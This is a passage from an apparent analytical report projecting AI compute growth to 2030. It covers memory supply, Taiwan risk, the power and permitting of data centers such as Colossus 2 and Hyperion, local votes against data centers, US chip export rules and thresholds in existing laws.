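Samsung and SK hynix are adding capacity and moving to newer processes, but they have also used the shortage to sell more of their output under long-term contracts. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung*. SK hynix has committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. In October it told investors that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting contracts still under negotiation, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. These contracts make it safer to build new plants but leave less memory for other buyers. This may be why the industry sources in Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters.

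Memory manufacturers expect a longer shortage than market researchers do. Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028. SK hynix expects it to peak in 2027 and continue through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the supply gap to narrow significantly in 2027 and saw a possible downturn in 2029, according to Chiang (2026) in *Sigmaintell*. TrendForce predicted in late November that DRAM prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and start falling in the first quarter of 2028. This depends on growth in server shipments slowing, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

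Companies selling multi-year contracts have an incentive to predict a long shortage. TrendForce's forecasts also call for caution, because the firm has repeatedly underestimated the size of the market. In May, *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised TrendForce's forecast for 2026 memory sales from $552 billion to $889 billion, and the firm's November figures imply about $1 trillion.

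The forecast cuts of November 2026 have so far done little to ease the DRAM shortage. Chinese cloud companies reduced their orders for 2027 because they could not get enough GPUs, already had large inventories and were slow to earn money from AI. But North American companies quickly bought the DRAM this freed, as 권 reported in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026). For flash storage, however, the Chinese cuts exceeded the extra North American orders. Flash output should grow 25% to 30% in 2027, and TrendForce expects all flash prices to be falling by the second quarter.

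TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, which is still 69% more than in 2026. Its combined forecast for DRAM and flash is about $1.57 trillion, up from $1.28 trillion in May. By its quarterly estimates, ordinary DRAM will cost 8% to 31% more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

SemiAnalysis cut its HBM forecast for 2026 to 2030 by 30% and its chip forecast by 17%, according to 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元*. The cuts matter more for later years, because plants that manufacturers planned during the shortage could open into a surplus if demand is that much lower. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors were already worried about a surplus in July.

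### Supply compared with the 2024 estimate

Despite these shortages, new capacity has grown at a rate in the upper half of the range that Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study assumed. The study estimates how many chips one developer could use for training in 2030. Because it assumes that developer has a fifth of the supply, each estimate also implies a world total. The last column of the table shows how fast the stock would have to grow from the end of 2026 to reach each total, assuming 2026 sales follow the trend and bring the stock to 53 million.

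| Case in the 2024 study | One developer (million H100-equivalents) | Implied world stock (million) | Growth per year needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 100 | 1.2× |
| Median | 100 | 500 | 1.75× |
| High | 400 | 2,000 | 2.5× |

The low case is now almost certain, since the industry would reach it in less than two years at its 2026 rate of chip sales. Even if spending stayed flat after 2027, the world would pass the median. If the trend in new capacity continued to 2030, the result would be 2.2 billion H100-equivalents, slightly more than the high case. Epoch AI's estimates were an 80% interval, so in 2024 it would have considered today's trend for 2030 close to the most that factories could plausibly deliver.

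Wei expects very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then. In July TSMC foresaw no bottleneck in its own expansion, but by October it acknowledged that manufacturing equipment was in short supply. If demand stays strong, output might therefore grow at the recent rate for another year or two and more slowly after that, as equipment and cleanrooms become harder to add.

### Price-performance

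Epoch AI estimates that price-performance (computing speed per dollar) has improved by 49% a year. This rate is an average over jumps between chip generations. A new generation offers far more speed for somewhat more money, and prices then change little until the next one. With two years between generations, 49% a year means that each generation offers about 2.2 times as much speed per dollar as the last. If the same jump took three years, the annual rate would fall to 30%.

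Better manufacturing processes account for only a small part of this. TSMC's next major process, A14, should reach volume production in 2028, about three years after the 2-nanometer process it follows. It will fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area and run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. Together these gains amount to at most 38%, or about 11% a year. The rest has to come from better chip designs, more advanced packaging and memory, or lower profit margins.

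The table shows how compute changes at different rates of improvement if spending rises 70% a year, the recent rate for the largest cloud companies. It also shows how fast spending would have to rise to keep new capacity growing 2.5× a year.

| Price-performance growth per year | Growth of new capacity | New capacity in 2030 as a multiple of 2026 | Spending growth needed for 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
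| 1.49× | 2.5× | 41 | 1.7× |
| 1.3× | 2.2× | 24 | 1.9× |
| 1.1× | 1.9× | 12 | 2.3× |
| None | 1.7× | 8 | 2.5× |

If price-performance improved only as fast as the manufacturing process, the same money would buy less than a third as much new capacity in 2030 as it would if the trend continued. Buyers would have to more than double their spending every year to make up the difference, and investors are already cautious.

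Scarcity can have the same effect even when chips improve on schedule, because sellers keep the gain as profit. Wei said in July that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin; TSMC's was 67.7%. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three large memory makers will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, and reports growing expectations that their margins will stay above those of earlier cycles.

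SemiAnalysis's November forecast depends on prices and margins falling. If silicon still cost as much in 2029 as in 2027, the spending in that forecast would buy less than half as much silicon as it projects. The shortage that SK hynix predicts through 2030 would therefore limit compute by keeping prices high, even if every factory opens on time.

### Dependence on Taiwan

Taiwan is the weakest point in the supply chain because TSMC makes most of its advanced chips there. An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop deliveries to every accelerator designer at once. Most of TSMC's new capacity will also be in Taiwan, where it plans to build 13 advanced wafer and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six overseas. The 2-nanometer lines now increasing production are also in Taiwan, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. TSMC should start making 3-nanometer chips in Arizona in the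 third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

In July TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to a total of $265 billion, and it has since begun evaluating sites in Texas. The extra money will pay for wafer and packaging plants. Wei gave no firm schedule for the plants, saying it would depend on the market. American wafers reduce the risk only if someone can also package them outside Taiwan.

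If no new accelerators reached customers in 2028, the world would stay at the 137 million H100-equivalents that the trend projects for the end of 2027 instead of reaching about 345 million. If the factories then resumed undamaged, compute would run roughly a year behind the trend. If they were destroyed, the delay would be much longer, because new plants would have to be built and equipped elsewhere without TSMC's main workforce. In either case, existing chips would keep running, and a developer could still train a larger model by using a larger share of them.

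Extrapolation leaves out the risk of a long interruption, because none has happened since the trend began. Even a 2% chance each year would add up to about 8% over the four years to the end of 2030.

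## Electric power and the building of gigawatt data centers

Accelerators need a building with enough electricity to run them. The largest such site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns and shares with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. SpaceXAI built it in under two years by generating its own electricity from gas.

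### How SpaceXAI built Colossus 2

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had already turned a Memphis warehouse into Colossus 1 in 122 days, as Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of SemiAnalysis recount. Colossus 2 also began with an existing building. The table combines the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* with Epoch AI's newer figures for November. The timeline relies on satellite images, company filings and counts of cooling equipment.

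| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Capital cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (land clearing) | 0 | 0 | |
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | 9.1 |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | 18.6 |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 35.8 |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 | 58.0 |

The first chips were running less than eight months after workers began clearing land. The site's total power, including cooling, passed a gigawatt by June 2026, within 16 months.

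According to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, the local grid could not supply that much power on SpaceXAI's schedule. The company instead installed trailer-mounted gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 it had 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power at the time, or about 1,320 MW with Epoch AI's standard allowance for cooling and other losses. The turbines' capacity was about a third more than that, a sensible reserve for a site that depends on its own generators, since some turbines will always be out of service.

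### The dispute over the turbines

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines, which could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. It also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the case, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On 19 October, the judge rejected a government attempt to end the lawsuit. On 30 October, she ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources", according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss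 NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

SpaceXAI has agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines as it finishes a permanent 1.2 GW plant (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The state permit board approved 41 turbines for that plant in March and upheld the permit in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). By February 2027, Colossus 2 could need more than 2 GW including cooling, so SpaceXAI will have to get about 900 MW beyond what the plant supplies, either from the grid or from more generators.

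Fines alone are unlikely to deter a company from building this way. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day, the fines would total about $1.2 billion a year. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $9.5 billion to $11.4 billion at 946 MW. Mississippi also plans to fine SpaceXAI for starting work on data center buildings in Southaven without water permits. The company told investors that this could cost up to $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). Colossus 2 would earn that in about five hours. A court order to switch off the turbines would cost the company far more than these fines.

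### Meta's Hyperion

Meta is taking a slower approach at Hyperion, its campus in northeastern Louisiana, where the utility Entergy is building gas plants for the site. Workers began clearing land there in December 2024, two months earlier than at Colossus 2. In June 2026 Epoch AI still expected Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November, pushes that back by more than a year, projecting 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million at the end of 2029.

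The new dates match Entergy's schedule for its gas plants. It expects to finish two, with a combined 1,508 MW, by the end of 2028 and another in 2029. Construction does not seem to be the cause, since by September 2026 three of the nine buildings were complete and several others had roofs and most of their cooling. No chips are running in the buildings yet. Meta could start earlier if it found temporary power, as SpaceXAI did, so these dates are probably somewhat conservative.

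Hyperion could eventually become much larger. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the most expensive* reports plans for ten gas plants with a combined capacity of more than 7 GW, and a total cost above $200 billion. Epoch AI's projection for 2029 covers only 2.1 GW of IT power, at a cost of $78 billion.

The delay alone does not stop the largest site from growing. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have 2,263 MW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. With chips as efficient as those Epoch AI expects at Hyperion, Fairwater would hold up to 5.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site's computing capacity would then have to grow about 1.6× a year to reach 16 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2030, the number needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

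### Build times and the record for one site

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing and assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that it can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. Developers may therefore already own the land for sites that will open in 2030, even if nobody has cleared it.

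Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months (3.3× a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3× a year), so computing per watt has improved by about 1.4× a year.

The largest site's computing capacity cannot keep doubling every seven months until 2030. It would grow from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to about 170 million by the end of November 2030, and its power, doubling every ten months, would rise to about 35 GW. Even by the end of 2029, capacity would reach nearly 60 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times what Epoch AI projects for Hyperion. Epoch AI's list includes only sites where construction has begun, so larger ones may still appear, but none of the listed sites is close to the trend for 2029.

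### From chips to gigawatts

The power a data center needs is a product of three numbers:

power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

The watts per chip include the chip's share of the server's power, and the overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI uses an overhead of about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it knows more about a site. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 chips whose servers drew 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Other computing equipment raised this to 239 MW, and an overhead of 1.4 brings the total to about 335 MW. The cluster had 278,000 H100-equivalents, so it needed about 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 1 originally had 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of 150 MW, or 1,500 watts per H100.

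Epoch AI expects further efficiency gains. Its figures for Hyperion imply 394 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, less than half the 845 watts at Colossus 2 today. However, Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at individual sites are rough, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

To project the power of future training runs, it is easier to work with growth rates:

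growth of power = growth of compute / (growth of efficiency × growth of run length)

Longer training runs need less power because they spread the same work over more days. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, assumes that training compute grows 4.2× a year, efficiency improves 33% to 52% a year, and runs lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, down from 25% to 50% in the recent past. Power then grows 2.9× a year at the low end of both ranges (4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10)) and 2.3× at the high end, which is close to the historical rate of 2.2×.

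Epoch AI concludes from this that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Those two figures come from growth of 2.2× and 2.9× a year for five years, starting at about 80 MW. That starting point is low, since the cluster behind Grok 3 already had 150 MW, which would give 8 to 31 GW. But the method also assumes that developers respond to the limit on run length by building bigger clusters. The study acknowledges that they might accept slower growth in compute instead, and it did not model whether anyone could supply the power.

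Konstantin Pilz and colleagues used a simpler method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They collected data on more than 500 systems and extended the trend among the largest, whose power needs had doubled every year. They project that the largest system in 2030 will need 9 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware. Five doublings from Colossus 1's 300 MW in 2025 give a similar figure, 9.6 GW. So far the largest site is ahead of this trend, which would have reached only about 1 GW by November 2026. The projected cost looks low. At Colossus 2's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a 9 GW system would cost between $240 billion and $285 billion if the 9 GW includes cooling.

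A run of 10²⁹ FLOP does not require the upper end of these ranges. Sixteen million H100-equivalents at Hyperion's 394 watts each would draw 6.3 GW of IT power, or 7.6 to 8.8 GW in total. Chips bought in 2030 should need less power for the same compute.

### Total demand from AI

In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that US AI data centers had 5 GW of capacity and could have more than 50 GW by 2030, with more than 100 GW worldwide. The worldwide projection now looks too low. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 GW of capacity, including cooling. In September, Epoch AI estimated that 86 sites accounted for 44% of the world's AI compute, so the world total is probably a little over 40 GW. Capacity would need to grow only about 1.25× a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030.

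Data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, which would put AI's average consumption at roughly 25 to 35 GW. EPRI projects that all US data centers, including those that don't run AI, will use between 9% and 17% of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 4% or 5% now.

### Why power takes so long

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest part of building a data center. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several US metropolitan areas, partly because developers file requests for projects they may never build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, although the state's demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis classifies 311 GW as phantom data centers. A Texas law has slowed speculative filings by requiring applicants to prove that they control the land and to pay at least $100,000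 for a study.

Generating power on site avoids the queue for a grid connection, but developers still face a shortage of equipment. Buyers wait years for turbines, and several major manufacturers have sold out their main lines of electrical equipment for the next three to four years. A single small part can delay a large transformer. For one such part, a bushing for the device that adjusts voltage, one supplier quotes a delivery time of three to five years. New factories will not help soon. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Developers also compete for electricians and other skilled workers, and at Abilene they pay inflated wages and provide housing.

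Well-funded companies have found ways around most of these obstacles:

- They order transformers and switchgear long before construction starts and pay deposits to hold their place. For on-site generators, 10% to 15% of the price is now standard.
- They buy from Chinese manufacturers, which SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceXAI probably does for transformers.
- They assemble modules in factories, so that fewer workers are needed on site.
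- They pay utilities to build plants or batteries for them, as Meta and Oracle have done.

Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, are the newest alternative to turbines. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) reports that SpaceX has applied to install 4 GW of them for a $24 billion data center in Texas. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, $24 billion would buy only about 0.6 GW of computing, so that budget probably excludes most of the chips or covers only a first phase.

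Solar panels with batteries need no turbines, pipelines or air permits, but they take up a lot of land. Even in sunny places, panels average roughly a quarter of their peak output, so a steady gigawatt takes about 4 GW of panels and enough batteries to last the night. At five acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 20,000 acres, about five times the area of Hyperion.

Data centers could use more of the existing grid's capacity if they cut their demand at peak times, because utilities build the grid for a few hours of peak use each year. A data center that switches off for 100 hours a year loses about 1% of its computing time. The new Texas law requires large users to accept such cuts. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, each with its own power supply.

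### Whether half of the 2026 data centers were late

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that shortages of electrical equipment were holding back data center construction in the US. Its data came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW of new capacity in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Other outlets soon turned this into a claim that companies had delayed or canceled half of the year's data centers.

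Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that the count was wrong. According to their satellite data, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They also argued that most of the supposedly late projects could never have opened in 2026. One developer had announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its end-of-2026 forecast by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

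The rebuttal is convincing about the 50% figure, but it relies on a stable forecast, which is weaker evidence than finished buildings, and SemiAnalysis sells that forecast. The same article describes several real delays. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running by mid-December. Late equipment accounted for two months of the delay, and installing cooling and electrical systems took longer than putting up the building.

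The most serious case is a campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to operate for OpenAI. Its developers first applied for two separate gas plants, each expected to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules begin. State officials calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April, which solved the pollution problem but still required a new gas pipeline. The state had refused in March to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected no power before 2029. Epoch AI's November ranking gives 2028 as the completion date.

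Delays became more common later in the year. In November, SemiAnalysis pushed back its forecast for 5.8 GW of capacity, and deliveries to Microsoft also ran late. These delays are substantial, but they affect less than half of the buildout, and most of the delayed capacity should still arrive, a year or two late.

### Stopping growth, slowing it or raising its price

The price of electricity matters little to AI companies. A megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. At $100 each, a high price for a large industrial user, that costs less than $0.9 million, while the same megawatt earns $10 million to $12 million in annual revenue. Developers could pay double for power and still want more of it. Higher prices may affect other customers sooner. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Entergy has backed away from promises that its customers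 won't pay for Hyperion's power infrastructure.

Power therefore looks like a cause of delay for the largest training run. SpaceXAI installed nearly 1.8 GW of turbines in about a year, and a run of 10²⁹ FLOP needs four or five times that capacity, possibly spread across several sites. A developer that starts in 2027 or 2028 has enough time to install it.

Growth in the world's total compute is much harder to power. In the table, new capacity continues to grow 2.5× a year, and new chips are assumed to start at Colossus 2's 845 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent and become 1.4× more energy-efficient each year.

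| Year | New capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Watts each | New IT power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 845 | 28 |
| 2027 | 83 | 603 | 50 |
| 2028 | 208 | 431 | 90 |
| 2029 | 520 | 308 | 160 |
| 2030 | 1,299 | 220 | 286 |

The first two rows agree with Dylan Patel's forecast of 30 GW in 2026 and 50 GW in 2027, so the method seems sound. By 2030, however, the industry would have to add 286 GW in a single year, not counting power for cooling. That is about a quarter of total US generating capacity, and current orders for turbines and transformers give no sign that it is possible. If spending on chips stayed flat after 2027, the same assumptions give about 50 GW of new IT power every year, which is difficult but conceivable.

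Power will thus probably keep total compute below its trend from about 2028, if a shortage of money hasn't already done so. In December, SemiAnalysis cut its 2028 forecast to 38 GW outside China, less than half of what the trend requires, mainly because of weaker demand and financing.

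## Regulation, data center votes and chip export rules

Governments can change compute growth by restricting where companies build data centers, who may use the chips, or how large training runs may be. In November 2026, American voters restricted construction in dozens of towns, and the federal government restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. No major government limits the size of training runs, though proposals to slow frontier development have become much more concrete since September.

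### Local votes against data centers

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) reports that data centers lost all but one. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) gives utility bills and pollution as the main complaints.

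Ohio had 21 of the measures. Illinois had seven, some of them advisory. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them altogether. With hardware like that at Colossus 2, a 25-megawatt data center would hold about 21,000 H100-equivalents. That is plenty for many businesses, but a frontier training run uses about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

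After the elections, SemiAnalysis pushed back 5.8 GW of US data centers in its forecast, about 12% of what Dylan Patel expected the whole industry to add in 2027. This is the best guide to how much planned capacity is at risk. The largest campuses seem unaffected. New Albany, where Meta is building its Prometheus campus, is not among the nine Ohio towns Trapnell names, and Colossus 2, Hyperion and Fairwater are in other states.

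A developer rejected by one town can usually try another. But the new site may need its own land, permits and grid connection, and starting over in 2027 could easily delay a project by two years or more. Projects planned for 2029 and 2030 are therefore the most exposed to such delays, and they include most of the sites big enough for a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

### What a moratorium would cost

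A state can block many more sites than a town can. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. The legislature meets in January 2027. In Ohio, 71% of respondents to an October poll cited by Trapnell favored a temporary ban on new construction.

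Because the largest sites take almost two years to build, a halt to new construction in 2027 would mostly reduce the capacity that opens in 2029, and a halt in 2028 would reduce the capacity that opens in 2030. The table estimates the loss for the whole US, assuming that three quarters of the world's new capacity is built there, which is roughly the US share that Pilz and colleagues found among AI supercomputers. The estimates are upper limits because they also assume that nobody moves a project abroad or catches up afterward.

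| Capacity lost | Cut in the 2030 stock if chip spending is flat after 2027 | Cut if new capacity grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| The 5.8 GW that SemiAnalysis pushed back, if canceled | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| All US openings in 2029 | 19% | 18% |
| All US openings in 2030 | 27% | 45% |

The local votes are therefore too small to noticeably change a forecast for 2030, but a national moratorium late in the decade would change it a great deal. A halt in 2027 would leave time to recover, since the chips meant for the unbuilt data centers would still exist and developers could install them in 2030 or send them abroad. I think a full national halt is unlikely. State restrictions in 2027 are much more likely, and they would mostly move construction to other states.

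### Policies that speed building

Governments also help developers build. A July 2025 executive order directed US agencies to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer loans, grants and tax incentives. Colossus 2 might have opened later if Mississippi had required air permits for its temporary turbines from the start.

Faster permits raise the world's total compute only when there are more chips than existing data centers can run. If chips are the scarcer input, a permit in one state mostly attracts chips that would otherwise have gone to another site. Permits should therefore matter more toward the end of the decade, when continuing the trend would require more power than the industry seems able to install.

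Tax breaks affect compute less than their cost suggests. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers, which Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end, will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. The state's sales tax is 6.25%, so without the exemption a given budget would buy about 6% less equipment in Texas. Even if every buyer in the world faced the same tax, it would delay compute growth of 2.5× a year by less than a month.

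### The rule on remote access

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had begun mapping these rentals after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

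The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

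A threshold of 750 H100s is very low. In 90 days at 40% utilization, that many chips could do 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, about a ninth of what GPT-4 took in 2023. A lab can't avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of 50 connected buildings, because the rule adds up data centers that share work over a network. It could still rent small amounts at unconnected sites, which would help somewhat with serving customers but little with training a large model.

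The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs a license, even if it wasn't the original buyer. Data centers that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licenses, except when the final user is American.

Moonshot is among the companies that would suffer most from losing overseas Nvidia chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the lab expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses those chips entirely.

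How much of this happens will depend on enforcement. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips that probably reached Chinese users despite the earlier rules, including some bought by universities and some shipped through Southeast Asia. On 23 November, the Commerce Department blacklisted Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies.

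### How much China can build itself

Chinese companies that lose access to American chips have to rely mainly on Huawei. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest AI data centers in China but has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2 is 1.5 million, which lowers Horinger's share to between 5% and 6%.

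The site's compute is also expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and cost $6.4 billion, or about 2,100 watts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Both are roughly two and a half times the figures for Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is less of a problem than the shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

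*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output is about 4% of Nvidia's. The main reason is memory, because export controls keep foreign high-bandwidth memory out of China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

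US chip sales could increase China's computing power much faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would be about 9% of the world's projected capacity in 2026, based on the trend.

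### Whether export rules lower world compute

In the short run, rules about who gets chips mostly shift compute from one user to another. While chips are scarce, a data center in Malaysia that has to drop a Chinese customer will probably find a new one. The new customer may even use the machines to run a Chinese model, because Moonshot and others publish models that anyone can run. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure is already helping such models spread.

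If chips are in surplus in 2028, as SemiAnalysis expects, the loss of Chinese customers would mean fewer orders instead of more chips for other buyers. Controls on manufacturing equipment and memory also prevent Chinese factories from producing chips that would have added to the world's total.

The scenarios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* can put a bound on the size of the effect. They compare the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the looser scenario, Chinese firms rent American chips through US cloud companies. In the stricter one, the US enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws H200 licenses. The last column adds the two amounts and assumes that the US amount is the same in both scenarios.

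| China's own chip production by 2030 | US lead, loose controls | US lead, strict controls | Cut in combined compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5× | 17× | 12% |
| Strong | 3× | 5× | 10% |

Strict controls would therefore reduce Chinese firms' compute in 2030 by 40% to 70%, but reduce the two countries' combined compute by at most about an eighth. That eighth equals a month and a half of growth at 2.5× a year, or three to four months at 1.5× a year, which is about the rate that flat spending would give in 2030. The actual reduction should be smaller, because other buyers would take some of the chips. Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two scenarios most likely. The controls would hardly affect the largest training run, since American labs are expected to do it and would have fewer rivals for the chips.

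### Thresholds in existing laws

Several laws already mention training compute or the size of the developer, but they use these figures to decide who has duties.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
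| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $500 million in annual revenue for large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

A developer that passes a threshold can still use as much compute as it likes. Grok 4's training compute was already 50 times the European threshold and 5 times the Californian one, and a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be 10,000 times the European threshold and 1,000 times the Californian one. The duties cost very little money and staff time compared with a training cluster, so their direct effect on compute in 2030 is close to zero. They could have an indirect effect, because regulators who already receive reports on large models could more easily enforce a limit later. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that publishing safety practices is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

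### Proposals to slow the frontier

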